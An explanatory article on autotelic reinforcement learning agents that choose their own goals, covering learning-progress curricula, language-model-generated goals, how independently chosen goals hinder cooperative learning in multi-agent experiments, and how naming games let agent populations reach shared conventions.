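# How agents that set their own goals can agree on joint goals

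## Agents that choose their own goals, and how their goals can conflict

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error. At each step the agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a number, the reward. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose an action in each state. Training changes the policy to increase the total reward over an episode, which is one run from a starting state to success or a time limit. Later rewards usually count for less, because a reward that arrives k steps from now is multiplied by γ^k, where the discount factor γ is at most 1. Usually an engineer writes the reward function, for example +1 for winning a chess game and −1 for losing, and the agent learns that one task.

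In goal-conditioned reinforcement learning, the policy takes a description of the current goal as a second input, so one neural network can learn to push a cube to any point on a table instead of just one. *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2020) defines such an agent's goal as a compact description, such as the cube's target coordinates, paired with a function that measures progress. The function might return 1 once the cube is close enough to the target and 0 before that. If the cube ends up in the wrong place, the training procedure can relabel the attempt as a success at reaching that place, so the agent can learn from failures too. Researchers call this hindsight learning.

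An engineer may still decide which goal the agent practises, but intrinsic motivation lets the agent decide for itself. The term comes from psychology, where it covers the drives for novelty, surprise and getting better at something that lead to play and other activity with no evident use. In a machine, it is a reward that the agent computes for itself. The survey by Colas and colleagues distinguishes two families. Knowledge-based motivation typically rewards the agent for situations that its predictions did not fit. Competence-based motivation rewards it for reaching goals that it set itself. The survey calls agents of this second kind autotelic, from the Greek *auto* (self) and *telos* (end). An agent that only seeks surprise has no explicit goal that a second agent could share or obstruct.

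### The loop of an autotelic agent

An autotelic agent has a representation of the goals it can pursue. At the start of each episode, it samples one of them. It then follows a policy conditioned on that goal, computes its own reward for the outcome, and updates the policy. More advanced agents also update how they represent and sample goals.

*The Artificial Experimentalist* (Cvjetko, Hartl and colleagues, 2026) shows the loop in a simple form. Its agent is trained to intervene in Lenia, a cellular automaton, which is a grid of cells whose values change according to the values around them. Some Lenia patterns, called solitons, hold together and often travel across the grid. At the start of each episode, the agent draws a target for the total mass on the grid, a penalty for each intervention, and one of 85 update rules. At each of 150 steps, it can add mass around one point, remove some, or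 do nothing. Its reward at each step is lower the further the mass is from the target, and the penalty is subtracted whenever it intervenes. The agent isn't rewarded specifically for making solitons, but when the penalty is high, it loses the least reward by finding a pattern that sustains itself and so keeps the mass steady. The trained agent produces solitons at a high rate when the mass target is in the middle of the range.

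An agent can therefore count as choosing its own goals even when people wrote the list of possible goals and the reward function, and the agent only draws from the list at random. Colas and colleagues call any agent that selects its own goals autotelic, but they note that only a few systems also learn how to describe goals, which descriptions are valid and when a goal has been met. An agent that picks a goal at random has no stake in it and loses nothing by switching to another. That changes when the agent has reasons to prefer one goal to another.

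### Learning progress

The most common reason for an agent to choose a goal is learning progress. Practice on trivial or impossible goals is wasted, so the agent should practise goals on which its success rate is changing.

Colas, Fournier and colleagues (2018), in *CURIOUS*, give an exact version of the rule. Their agent is a simulated robot arm in front of two cubes, with four kinds of goal: reach a point, push a cube, pick and place a cube, and stack one cube on the other. The experimenters could add distracting goals, such as pushing a cube that lies out of reach. In about one episode in ten the agent tests itself and records a success as 1 and a failure as 0. Its competence C at a kind of goal is the average of the last *l* results, and its learning progress LP is the present value of C minus the value *l* tests earlier. With N kinds of goal, it then picks kind *i* with probability

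p(i) = ε/N + (1 − ε) · |LP(i)| / (sum of |LP| over all kinds)

The first term spreads a small share of practice, ε, evenly over everything. The second divides the remainder in proportion to progress. Take invented figures, with *l* = 10 and ε = 0.2:

| Kind of goal | Successes in the earlier ten tests | Successes in the last ten tests | LP | Probability of practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0.05 |
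| Push | 4 | 7 | +0.3 | 0.65 |
| Pick and place | 6 | 5 | −0.1 | 0.25 |
| Stack | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 |

Pushing gets a share of 0.2/4 + 0.8 × 0.3/0.4 = 0.65. Picking and placing gets a quarter of the practice, although the agent is getting worse at it, because the rule uses the absolute value of LP. Colas and colleagues chose this so that the agent returns to skills it is forgetting. The example also shows two weaknesses. First, the drop from six successes to five is a difference of one episode and could well be chance. Second, stacking gets the same small share as reaching, although the agent has mastered reaching and has never managed to stack, and the rule gives no way to distinguish an impossible goal from one that needs a little more practice.

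According to the survey, choosing goals by learning progress works better than choosing goals of medium difficulty when success depends on luck. If an agent reaches a goal half the time because of something random in the environment, the goal will always look moderately difficult, and an agent that favours medium difficulty will keep practising it without improving. An agent that follows learning progress will soon stop practising it, because its learning progress on that goal is about zero.

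An agent can test each kind of goal separately when there are four kinds, but not when there are thousands of goals written in plain language. In *MAGELLAN* (Gaven, Carta and colleagues, 2025), the agent instead predicts its own competence. The agent is a language model that learns by reinforcement in a text environment, and a second version of the same model learns to estimate, from the wording of a goal, the probability that the agent will achieve it. Learning progress is the difference between the current estimate and that of an older copy of the estimator. The model represents goals with similar meanings in similar ways, so a result on one goal also changes the estimates for similar goals. The agent mastered every goal in the test environment, while earlier methods failed unless experts had grouped the goals.

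Past progress on a goal is only a stand-in for how much an agent will gain from the next hour of practice. In *Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models*, Pappalardo, Herr and Rocktäschel (2026) show that the goal with the greatest expected progress is the best choice if all goals matter equally, practice on one goal has no immediate effect on the others, and that practice does not alter what the agent can gain from later practice. A single neural network that learns many goals will often violate the second condition, since any update can change its behaviour on all of them. To address this, they use a language model to estimate, before training, which goals help with which others and which untried goals are within reach. On 256 text goals in Craftax, a survival game with mining and crafting, this brought the largest gains when the aim was to learn one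 particular target goal. Over the whole set of goals, the gains were modest for a learner limited to basic actions and larger for one that could use learned behaviours as subroutines.

All of these agents practise alone. When a second agent is learning in the same environment, an agent's success rate also depends on what its partner does, so learning progress no longer reflects only the agent's own improvement.

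### Language models as a source of goals

In *Language and Culture Internalisation for Human-Like Autotelic AI*, Colas, Karch and colleagues (2022) observed that most autotelic agents had pursued concrete goals, such as making their visual input match a given image, and often drew these goals from effects they had already experienced. They proposed using language to go beyond such goals, because agents can combine familiar words to describe things that have not happened yet.

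Language models have since taken over much of this work. One reason is that there are too many learnable goals. An agent could keep kicking a ball into a net from slightly different positions and make progress each time. *OMNI* (2023) therefore added a large pre-trained model's judgement of which tasks people would find interesting, and reported better results than with random choice or learning progress alone. *OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024) extended the idea from picking tasks to inventing them. A language model proposes a task in words, such as crossing a bridge with moving segments, and then writes the code for the simulated world, the reward and the end of the episode. A check then compares the task with similar earlier ones and rejects it if it adds nothing new. If the task passes, a simulated robot trains on it, and the task goes into an archive that also holds the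 failures, which inform the next proposal.

OMNI-EPIC trains a separate specialist for each task. *Autotelic LLM-based exploration for goal-conditioned RL* instead trains one general agent on goals that a language model writes as reward code. The agent samples these goals by learning progress. In preliminary experiments, a higher proportion of them were learnable than of the goals generated by an adapted version of OMNI-EPIC.

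*CODE-SHARP* (Bornemann, Amadori and Cully, 2026) describes the most developed of these systems. Each goal is a short Python program with a test for success and a list of prerequisites. For example, the program for making a stone pickaxe checks whether the agent has wood and stone and is near a crafting table. If stone is missing, it switches the agent to the existing program for mining stone and rewards that first. The system adds a new program to its archive only if a trial copy of the agent improves its success rate by at least 0.05 when trained on that program. In Craftax-Classic, the resulting agents reached six times the median performance of earlier methods. In a simulated household, their median success rate was 66.7%, compared with 0% for the two earlier methods tested.

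Whether such goals are still the agent's *own* is debatable. The language model writes them, its criteria for what is worth doing come from human text, and the engineers supply a list of skill categories to keep the proposals varied. The learning agent contributes evidence about what it can currently learn. The answer matters less for joint goals than it may seem, because each agent still ends up with a private collection of goals and a private way of choosing from it.

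### Two agents in one room

*Autotelic Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Agent Environments* (Nisioti, Masquil and colleagues, 2022) studies two agents that choose their own goals in a shared environment. The paper divides goals into individual ones, which an agent can reach alone, and cooperative ones, which need at least one other agent to act as well. A cooperative goal becomes a joint goal once the agents adopt it together.

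Nisioti and colleagues illustrate the conflict with a room of doors and keys. A door opens when each of its locks meets the key of the same colour. An agent can carry at most one key, so it takes two agents to open a door. Suppose one door has a red and a green lock, and another has a green and a yellow one. The blue agent has sampled the red-green door as its goal, and the pink agent the green-yellow door. If blue fetches the red key and pink the green key, the red-green door opens, so blue succeeds and pink fails, even though neither mishandled its key. Each agent has its own goal, internal reward and way of sampling goals, and cannot see which goal the other has sampled. Nisioti and colleagues assume that both agents know the same set of possible goals, which may not hold for agents whose goals come from separate archives of programs.

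When two agents' goals meet in this way, they can stand in one of four relations.

**Compatible** goals are different goals that can both be achieved in the same episode. In an example from Nisioti and colleagues, if your housemate is going to buy pasta, you may decide to buy the sauce. Your housemate's goal is individual and yours depends on it, and you both get dinner. The two of you don't need to agree on your goals, but it helps if you know what your housemate plans to buy.

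**Mismatched** goals cannot both succeed, but neither agent would lose anything by switching to the other's goal. The two doors above are the standard case, provided that each agent values opening either door equally. If both agents get 1 when they pursue the same door, it makes no difference to either of them which door that is, and their only difficulty is picking the same one.

Goals are **ranked differently** when both agents want a joint goal but prefer different ones. For example, opening the red-green door might be worth 3 to blue and 1 to pink, opening the green-yellow door 1 to blue and 3 to pink, and opening neither 0 to both. Both agents gain from opening either door, but they disagree about which to open. Learning progress could produce these rankings without a designer setting them. If blue has already mastered the green-yellow door with another partner, it has little left to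 learn there, while pink may still be improving at that door and have nothing more to gain from the red-green one.

Finally, goals are **opposed** when one agent's success is the other's failure. Blue aims to have the red-green door open at the end of the episode and pink aims to have it shut, so no combination of keys satisfies both.

Mismatched and opposed goals are easy to confuse because one agent can succeed while the other fails in both cases, as in the original door example. They differ in whether the agents would accept other goals. Two agents that drew their doors at random can fix the failure by changing goals, but if one agent values only an open door and the other only a shut one, nothing they tell each other will help. The relation therefore depends on how much each agent values the alternatives as well as on the pair of goals, and the same pair can move from one relation to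 another as the agents learn. The agents themselves may find it hard to tell which relation holds, because an agent whose door stayed shut records a reward of zero in every case.

These conflicts require different steps to reach and keep a joint goal. When goals are mismatched, a signal before acting or a convention about which door to try can be enough, since neither agent has a reason to mislead the other or to resist. When agents rank the goals differently, each may know exactly what the other has chosen and still hold out for its own door, so they have to bargain. An agent that has settled for its second choice may also have a reason to abandon it halfway, so the agents need a separate way to keep to the goal. When goals are opposed, signalling or bargaining over that one door cannot produce a joint goal. The agents can only take turns, trade something else, or let the stronger one get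 its way.

In Nisioti and colleagues' experiments, the agents navigate to landmarks, draw their goals uniformly from a common set, and earn the same reward for any cooperative goal. No goal in that set requires another agent to fail. So the agents can have compatible or mismatched goals, but they cannot rank goals differently or have directly opposed ones.

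## Why goals chosen independently leave joint tasks unlearned

Two agents that know the same goals and value them equally can still struggle to learn the ones that require both agents, because each picks its goal without regard to the other. Nisioti and colleagues formalized this as a learning problem and measured how much choosing goals independently hurts learning.

### The formal problem

They call it the decentralised intrinsically motivated skills acquisition problem. The agents have to acquire skills, meaning the ability to reach any goal in a large set, and nobody coordinates their learning. The definition is a tuple of seven elements, (N, S, {O_n}, {A_n}, T, {R_n^g}, {D_n(G)}):

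| Element | Meaning |
|---|---|
| N | the set of agents; n stands for any one of them |
| S | the possible states of the environment, including the agents in it |
| O_n | what agent n observes, which may be less than the full state |
| A_n | the actions open to agent n |
| T | the probability of each next state, given the present state and the actions of all agents |
| R_n^g | the reward that agent n gives itself when its goal is g |
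| D_n(G) | the probabilities with which agent n draws its goal from G, the set of all goals |

The first five elements are a standard description of several agents that each see only part of their surroundings. The last two make the agents autotelic. In an earlier formulation, the multi-goal Markov game, a supervisor hands out the goals and all agents use the same reward function. Here each agent chooses its own goals and has its own reward function, so the definition allows agents to rank goals differently, although they don't in the experiments.

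The difficulty is that the next state, given by T, depends on everyone's actions, but each agent uses R_n^g to reward itself only for its own goal, as in the room of doors and keys.

During training, each agent draws its own goal and learns from its own reward, so the two agents seldom work on the same goal. During evaluation, the experimenters assign both agents the same randomly drawn goal and measure their reward and the time they take. Nisioti and colleagues motivate this test with a company that leaves a team of cleaning robots in its offices to practise unsupervised. The company will later ask two of them to carry a heavy table, and it needs to know that they can.

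### A room with six landmarks

The experiments take place in a simulated two-dimensional room with six coloured landmarks on its walls. Two agents start each episode at random positions. At every step, each agent observes its distance and angle to the walls, the landmarks and the other agent, then sets one control to push itself forwards or backwards and another to turn. Each agent learns with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm. In the main experiments the policy network has no memory, so an agent can respond to the other agent's current position but not to its earlier ones.

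A goal is a string of six digits, one for each landmark. The goal 100000 requires an agent at the first landmark, and 100100 requires one at the first and another at the fourth. The six goals with a single 1 are individual, and the 6 × 5 / 2 = 15 goals with two 1s are cooperative. The agents draw uniformly from these 21 goals.

The reward doesn't depend on which agent stands on which landmark. If blue's goal is the first landmark and pink happens to go there, blue gets the reward. An agent that has reached its goal stops while the other continues, up to a limit of 500 steps. A cooperative goal gives a reward of 1 and an individual goal gives 1/β, with β = 2 in the main experiments, because agents can often get more by cooperating than by acting alone.

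### How often independent choices match

The figures in this subsection are calculated from the set-up, not measured. Two agents that each draw one of 21 goals can draw 21 × 21 = 441 pairs. In 15 of these, both agents have the same cooperative goal, so the chance of a match is 15/441, or about 3.4%. Both agents draw a particular cooperative goal, such as 100100, in an average of one episode out of 441.

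With three agents, the chance that all of them draw the same cooperative goal is 15/9,261, or about 0.16%. A third agent helps when a goal needs only two, because at least two of the three share a cooperative goal in about 9.9% of episodes. When a goal needs every agent, each additional agent divides the chance that they all draw the same one by 21.

An agent can also reach a cooperative goal when its partner has a different one. Suppose blue draws 100100, the first and fourth landmarks. Three of pink's 21 possible goals fit this one: the same pair, the first landmark alone, or the fourth alone. Another 8 combine one of blue's landmarks with one other. In those cases, blue succeeds if pink goes to the shared landmark and blue goes to its own other landmark, but then pink misses its goal. The remaining 10 include neither of blue's landmarks, so blue can succeed only by accident.

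In 330 of the 441 goal pairs (75%), the agents cannot satisfy both goals at the same moment. An episode with one of these pairs is counted as infeasible below. If a stopped agent still counts as occupying its landmark, both agents could succeed one after the other in 240 of the 330 cases, but one of them would first have to go to a landmark outside its own goal to serve the other's goal, which it cannot see. In the other 90 cases, they could not both succeed even this way.

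| Landmarks | Goals | Cooperative goals | Both agents draw the same cooperative goal | Both goals cannot hold at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 3 | 8.3% | 33% |
| 6 | 21 | 15 | 3.4% | 75% |
| 12 | 78 | 66 | 1.1% | 92% |

Two agents with thousands of goals each, like those that language models can now generate, would almost never match by chance.

### What happens when the goals match

To test whether matching goals matter, Nisioti and colleagues let the agents draw their own goals but overrode the draw in a fixed share of training episodes, giving both agents the same goal. They compared three conditions, in which they overrode the draw in none, half, or all of the episodes, and ran each condition 20 times with different random seeds.

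| Episodes with an imposed shared goal | Final evaluation reward | Specialisation score |
|---|---|---|
| None (independent choice) | 0.828 ± 0.044 | 0.72 ± 0.05 |
| Half | 0.913 ± 0.003 | 0.81 ± 0.05 |
| All | 0.917 | 0.92 ± 0.08 |

Pairs of agents that chose their goals independently earned the lowest reward and took longer to reach their goals. They lost reward mainly on cooperative goals. When Nisioti and colleagues removed the individual goals from both training and evaluation, the gap between the conditions widened.

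An individual goal earns a reward of only 0.5, so the rewards are not success rates. The weighting of goals in the evaluation is also unclear. If all 21 counted equally, a pair that never failed would average (6 × 0.5 + 15 × 1)/21 = 0.857, but two of the three conditions scored more than that, so cooperative goals must have had extra weight. If one evaluation goal in six was individual, the maximum would be 0.917, which is what the pairs with imposed goals scored. If that guess is right and the independent pairs solved every individual goal, their 0.828 would mean they succeeded on about 89% of cooperative goals. "Unlearned" is therefore too strong for this room, where the independent pairs learned most of the joint tasks, but less reliably and with slower solutions.

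Even with a shared goal, the two agents still have to divide the landmarks between them. Otherwise, both may head for the first and leave the fourth empty. An agent without memory cannot see which way its partner is moving, so Nisioti and colleagues expected the pairs to fall into a fixed division of labour, with one agent always taking, say, the leftmost landmark. They measured this specialisation as the share of episodes in which an agent with a cooperative goal went to its preferred landmark. The score is 0.5 for an agent with no preference and 1 for an agent that always goes to the same landmark.

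Specialisation rose with alignment, as the table shows, probably because a habit helps only if the partner has the complementary one, and partners who seldom share a goal have little chance to develop such habits together. Habit alone cannot explain how some pairs almost never fail. If two agents each kept to complementary habits 92% of the time and deviated independently, they would split up correctly in only about 85% of episodes (0.92² + 0.08²), so these pairs must also be adjusting to each other's position. The table's specialisation scores and rewards may come from different runs, because the figure showing the scores in Nisioti and colleagues' published version is labelled β = 4, while the rewards come from runs with β = 2.

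### Noisy feedback or too many infeasible episodes

Nisioti and colleagues considered two explanations for the poor results of independent choice. The first is noisy feedback. An agent that receives zero reward cannot tell whether it acted badly or its partner's goal made success impossible, so it may unlearn correct behaviour. The second is that so many episodes are infeasible that the agents get too little useful practice in the time available. The two problems need different remedies, because telling each agent the other's goal should remove the noise but won't make an infeasible pair of goals feasible.

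The experimenters therefore trained pairs in which the agents still drew their goals independently but each could see both goals. These agents learned which combinations could not be achieved, and their value estimates, the rewards they predicted, were very low for two cooperative goals with no landmark in common. Some also learned to use a partner's habits. In one run, when the partner's goal was the first and third landmarks, the agent predicted a high reward for most cooperative goals that included the first landmark, apparently because the partner usually went there. Yet these pairs did no better in evaluation than pairs whose agents saw only their own goals. Nisioti and colleagues concluded that the cause was the number of infeasible episodes, not the noise.

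A further variant weakens that conclusion. PPO trains a second network, the critic, which estimates value during training and plays no part in choosing actions. In this variant, each critic saw both agents' goals, observations and actions, while each policy still saw only its own agent's goal. These pairs also learned to recognise hopeless combinations of goals, and they did better than the pairs whose policies saw both goals, though not as well as pairs with matched goals. Performance stayed the same when the experimenters limited the critic's input to both goals and one agent's own observations and actions. The drop in performance therefore came from feeding both goals to the policy. Nisioti and colleagues acknowledge that such a policy may need more tuning or be harder to train.

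This caveat is plausible because a policy that sees only its own goal has 21 cases to learn, while one that sees both goals has 441. Evaluation uses only the cases in which the two goals are the same, and each of those comes up in one training episode out of 441. A network can apply some of what it learns from similar cases, but it gets very little direct practice on the cases used in evaluation.

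Later work also suggests that an agent can have information about its partner's goal and fail to use it. In *Learning When to Cooperate Under Heterogeneous Goals*, Taylor-Davies, Bramley and Lucas (2026) trained a single agent to work with a teammate whose goals might or might not overlap with its own. The agent saw a slightly noisy cue to the teammate's goals. In one task, each of four corner tiles in a grid was worth 1 to some agents and 0 to others, and only if both agents went to the same corner. A centre tile was worth 0.2 to an agent on its own. When the two had no rewarding corner in common, agents trained with every method sometimes headed for a corner anyway, and those trained with plain PPO chose the centre tile less than 30% of the time. Taylor-Davies and colleagues' method trains one network to choose a goal and another to carry it out, because the best goal depends on the partner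 but the way to reach it is much the same whoever the partner is. This method got more reward than the alternatives in both of their environments. The agents in the landmark room could not choose their goals, so one that recognised its goal as hopeless still had to pursue it until the episode ended.

Memory might also have helped, by letting an agent infer its partner's goal from the partner's movements. Nisioti and colleagues replaced the policy with a recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next. This was the worst method in evaluation when goals were independent, but the same kind of network reached the maximum reward with imposed goals, so it could learn the tasks. They note that a larger network or other settings might have done better.

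An agent can learn about its partner's goals from the partner's behaviour. In a fruit-collecting task, Taylor-Davies and colleagues added a component that learned to predict the teammate's actions. This component raised returns by 5.5% when the cue to the teammate's goals was nearly noise-free, by 95% when the cue was very noisy, and by 143% when there was no cue. But only one agent was learning in that experiment. In the landmark room, each agent would have had to interpret a partner whose behaviour was still changing.

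The variant with the better-informed critic is the easiest to interpret, because it reduces the noise without giving the policy more to learn. It recovers only part of the loss. Infeasible episodes are the most natural explanation for the rest, since the loss rises and falls with their share. Imposing a shared goal in half the episodes cuts the infeasible share from 75% to about 37%, and nearly all the loss disappears. With three landmarks the share is 33%, and independent pairs catch up with the others. With six landmarks and only cooperative goals the share is 93%, and the gap is wider than in the main experiment.

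These comparisons also change other things. A room with three landmarks has fewer goals to learn, and removing the individual goals takes away easy practice that helps agents learn the cooperative ones faster. The descriptions of the smaller room also conflict, with the main text at one point calling the differences between methods more pronounced there and the appendix calling them less pronounced. Training independent pairs for about four times as long would be a more direct test, because they would then experience as many feasible episodes as pairs with imposed goals. If they then caught up, that would suggest that choosing goals independently mostly slows learning.

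### Learning separately towards one goal

Agents can learn independently, each updating from its own observations, without choosing their goals independently. In *Self-Supervised Goal-Reaching Results in Multi-Agent Cooperation and Exploration*, Nimonkar, Shah and colleagues (2025) kept the learning largely independent but gave all agents the same goal. They tested this in battles modelled on the video game StarCraft II, where a team had to reduce the enemy's total health to zero and received no signal until it won. Each unit acted on its own observations, but all units shared one policy network. In one battle setting, the method won about three times as often as the best standard method tested. In the other four, it was the only method that won any battles. Different types of unit also learned to behave differently, some attacking from a distance and others closing in. Agents can therefore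 learn a hard joint task without a central controller, as long as they are all pursuing it.

Part of the method might also help agents whose goals don't match. Nimonkar and colleagues apply hindsight learning to the whole group, so the team can still learn from a lost battle by treating what it did achieve as the goal. In the landmark room, two agents that end an infeasible episode at the second and fifth landmarks have achieved the goal 010010, and relabelling the episode with that goal would turn it into practice. It is uncertain whether this would work with independent goals, because the relabelled episode shows how the partner acts when it pursues a different goal, and it may act differently when both agents pursue the same one.

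### Why learning progress did not produce a curriculum

According to *Emergent communication through curiosity-driven multi-agent reinforcement learning*, from the French research institute Inria, where the experiments originated, agents that each follow their own curiosity select different goals, which makes their skills more diverse but obstructs cooperation. In the main experiments, though, the agents drew their goals at random.

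Nisioti and colleagues also ran a small study in which agents chose goals by learning progress, with the same formula as the solo robot arm. They hoped that both agents would master the easy individual goals first and then turn to the cooperative ones at about the same time, which might make their goals match more often. They had to change only how competence was measured. The robot arm used separate test episodes, but here each agent estimated its competence from its ordinary training rewards, so that goal selection stayed decentralised.

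The new rule brought no improvement. The learning-progress curves for individual goals looked like those of an agent training alone, but the curves for cooperative goals were noisy and never settled, and the agents ended up choosing goals more or less at random.

The reason is that an agent's competence at a cooperative goal is partly a fact about its partner. Let q(h) be the probability that the partner chooses goal h, and s(g, h) the probability that the agent reaches its own goal g when the partner is pursuing h. The agent's measured competence at g is then, on average,

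C(g) = sum over all h of q(h) · s(g, h)

C(g) can change because s changes, which reflects learning by one or both agents, or because q changes, which only means the partner is choosing differently. Learning progress does not separate these two causes.

In an invented example, blue has fully mastered a cooperative goal, so it succeeds whenever pink's goal fits and fails otherwise. If pink chooses at random, its goal fits in 3 cases out of 21, and blue's competence is 0.14. If pink's interests then shift so that its goal fits in 9 cases out of 21, blue's competence rises to 0.43, and the formula records progress of 0.29 although blue has learned nothing. When the rate falls back to 3 in 21, the formula records an equal amount of forgetting. Because the formula uses the absolute value of the change, both shifts make blue practise this goal more. Chance adds further error, because even if pink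 keeps choosing at random, blue's measured competence will typically differ by about 0.16 between one set of ten attempts and the next. Averaging over more attempts would reduce this error, but the estimate would then respond more slowly to real learning.

Even with a perfect curriculum, the agents would rarely have chosen the same goal. If both had moved on to the 15 cooperative goals and chose among them at random, they would pick the same one in 1 episode out of 15 (6.7%), about twice the rate for agents that draw from all 21 goals. To match more often, one agent's choice has to depend on the other's. Nisioti and colleagues' signalling procedure makes this happen, and its final reward is close to that of imposed goals.

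## Language games: how a population reaches shared conventions

A signal sent before acting helps two agents choose the same goal only if both take it to mean the same thing. If nobody gives them a shared vocabulary, they have to create one. Any word will do for any goal, as long as everyone uses it the same way. An arbitrary rule like this is a convention, and each agent follows it because the others do. In the 1990s, the Belgian AI researcher Luc Steels began to study how robots and simulated agents could create conventions through language games. These are short exchanges in which one agent refers to something and another tries to understand.

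### The naming game

The simplest of these is the naming game. Baronchelli (2017), in *A gentle introduction to the minimal Naming Game*, describes a version with as few rules as possible. Each of N agents has an inventory, a list of words that starts out empty. Every exchange then follows the same steps:

1. The simulation draws two agents at random and makes one the speaker and the other the hearer.
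2. The speaker picks a topic. The minimal version has only one object to name, so the topic never changes.
3. The speaker says a word for the topic, drawn at random from its inventory. If the inventory is empty, it invents a word.
4. If the hearer has the word in its inventory, the exchange succeeds, and both agents delete every other word. If not, the exchange fails, and the hearer adds the word to its list. It knows what the word refers to because the speaker points at the object.

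Here is an invented run with three agents, A, B and C:

| Exchange | What happens | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A invents *bako* and says it to B, who adds it | bako | bako | – |
| 2 | C invents *tiru* and says it to B, who adds it | bako | bako, tiru | tiru |
| 3 | B says *tiru* to A, who adds it | bako, tiru | bako, tiru | tiru |
| 4 | A says *bako* to B, who knows it | bako | bako | tiru |
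| 5 | B says *bako* to C, who adds it | bako | bako | tiru, bako |
| 6 | C says *bako* to A, who knows it | bako | bako | bako |

From now on every exchange succeeds and nothing changes. The agents settled on *bako* by luck, because A was just as likely to say *tiru* in the fourth exchange. The game would then have ended at once with all three agents using *tiru*.

With only two agents the game is trivial, because the first exchange introduces a word and the second succeeds. Larger groups are harder, because pairs that have never met invent competing words.

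### How one word wins

In a large population of N agents, the game passes through three phases. First, the agents invent words. An agent invents one only if it speaks rather than listens in its first exchange, which happens half the time, so about N/2 different words come into use. In the second phase, these words spread. Most exchanges fail, and each failure adds a word to the listener's inventory. In the third phase, the inventories overlap enough for successes to become common. After each success, both agents keep only the word they agreed on, which makes that word more frequent, and the population moves quite abruptly to a single word.

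Baronchelli reports that the number of exchanges N agents need to reach consensus grows roughly as N^1.5, as does the peak total number of words they hold. Doubling the population therefore requires about 2.8 times as many exchanges, with each agent taking part in about 1.4 times as many. The number of words per agent at the peak grows roughly as N^0.5.

*In-depth analysis of the Naming Game dynamics* (2008) explains the exponent with a short argument about the peak, which can be worked through roughly as follows. Suppose each agent holds k words, and the N/2 words in circulation are equally common. A hearer then knows the speaker's word with probability 2k/N. A failure adds one word to the total, while a success removes almost 2k, since two agents each drop all their words but one. At the peak, gains and losses balance:

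1 − 2k/N = (2k/N) · 2k

For large N the left side is close to 1, so k is about √N/2. In a population of 10,000, each agent would have to remember around 50 names for one object. The whole population then holds about N^1.5/2 words, and since a failed exchange adds only one word, reaching that total takes on the order of N^1.5 exchanges.

These figures assume that any agent can meet any other. Restricting the contacts changes them:

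| Who can meet whom | Words held by all agents at the peak | Exchanges to consensus |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone can meet anyone | N^1.5 | N^1.5 |
| Neighbours on a line | N | N^3 |
| Neighbours on a square grid | N | N^2 |
| Contacts in a complex network, such as a social one | N | about N^1.4 |

An agent with a fixed number of neighbours needs only a fixed amount of memory, however large the population. On a line or a grid, though, different regions settle on different words, and the borders between them take a long time to disappear. Complex networks avoid most of this delay because any two agents are only a few links apart.

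### The autotelic principle

Real vocabularies have many words, so the speaker has to choose a topic, which it does at random in the standard models. *Scaling the impact of active topic choice in the Naming Game* (Schueller and Oudeyer, 2016) points out that these models work poorly with many meanings and words, probably because too many conventions compete at once. A curious speaker could instead choose topics that suit what it and its partners already know.

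Steels (2004), in *The Autotelic Principle*, proposed a general rule for such choices, based on the psychological idea of flow, the absorption people feel when a task is just difficult enough for their skill. In *The Architecture of Flow*, Steels argued that serious learning needs a longer-lasting motivation than the thrill of a roller coaster, one that keeps the learner looking for new challenges and persisting through hard periods.

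In a machine, the principle works as a feedback loop. Each component of the agent, such as the one that finds words for objects, has challenge parameters that set how complex its tasks are. The component tracks its own performance. A controller raises the challenge when the component performs well and has little left to learn at the current settings, and lowers it when the component keeps failing.

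Unlike learning progress, the autotelic principle compares performance with the level of challenge. An agent that uses it therefore has a clear response when a task is still too hard, which is to try something simpler and come back later. But the agent can misjudge tasks that depend on luck, because bad luck looks like a lack of skill.

Researchers who study how languages emerge usually control the difficulty of the agents' exchanges themselves, by introducing new kinds of scene or grammar in stages. Cornudella and colleagues instead let simulated agents set the difficulty using the autotelic principle, and the agents progress from single words to utterances of several words. In *Complexity Reduction in the Negotiation of New Lexical Conventions*, Schueller, Loreto and Oudeyer (2018) cite a 2015 simulation by Cornudella, Van Eecke and van Trijp as evidence that agents who manage their own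 learning also agree on a vocabulary sooner.

### Choosing the topic

In *Active Learning Strategies and Active Control of Complexity Growth in Naming Games*, Schueller and Oudeyer (2015) let speakers choose their topics with simple rules of thumb, but the rules needed careful tuning to the size of the population and the vocabulary. The 2018 method replaces those rules with an estimate of how well others would understand the agent.

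An agent cannot look into the others' vocabularies, but it can remember how they have used words. For each meaning, it stores the words used in the last τ exchanges about it. For each word, it stores the last τ meanings. From these records it estimates P(w|m), the probability that another agent uses word w for meaning m, and P(m|w), the probability that another agent understands w as m. It then calculates how often an exchange between its own vocabulary and this estimated one would succeed. With M meanings in all, its chance of being understood as a speaker is

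S = (1/M) · sum over all m and w of P_own(w|m) · P_others(m|w)

The agent makes the same calculation for itself as a hearer and averages the two. Schueller and colleagues call the result the local approximated probability of success. An agent that has only one record for a meaning still divides by τ, so it does not become certain after a single good exchange.

An agent uses the estimate to make two decisions. The first is whether to introduce a new topic. An agent that knows words for K of the M meanings can reach an estimate of at most K/M, and it starts on a new meaning only when it reaches that maximum. With τ = 2, this happens when the last two records for every meaning and word it knows agree with its own usage.

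If the agent isn't yet at the maximum, it has to decide which familiar meaning to talk about. It favours meanings whose recent use raised its estimate. With a weight r(m) for these recent gains, it picks meaning m with probability

p(m) = γ/K + (1 − γ) · r(m) / (sum of r over known meanings)

This rule is the same as the simulated robot arm's, except that it uses progress towards agreement instead of learning progress and counts a fall in the estimate as zero.

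Schueller and colleagues tested the method with 40 agents, 40 meanings and 40 words, averaging over eight runs. The results depended on τ:

| How the speaker chooses | Time to a shared vocabulary | Associations an agent stores on the way |
|---|---|---|
| At random | Longest | Rises far above 40, then falls back to 40 |
| By estimate, τ = 1 | Slower than with τ = 2 | Peaks at about half the random-choice maximum |
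| By estimate, τ = 2 | About a quarter of the time | Stays below 40 until the end |
| By estimate, larger τ | Increases steadily with τ | Stays below 40 until the end |

With τ = 2, the whole population agreed after each of the 40 agents had spoken about each meaning only about 15 times, which is about 24,000 exchanges in total. The 40 associations are the final vocabulary, one word for each meaning, so these agents stored almost nothing that they later had to discard.

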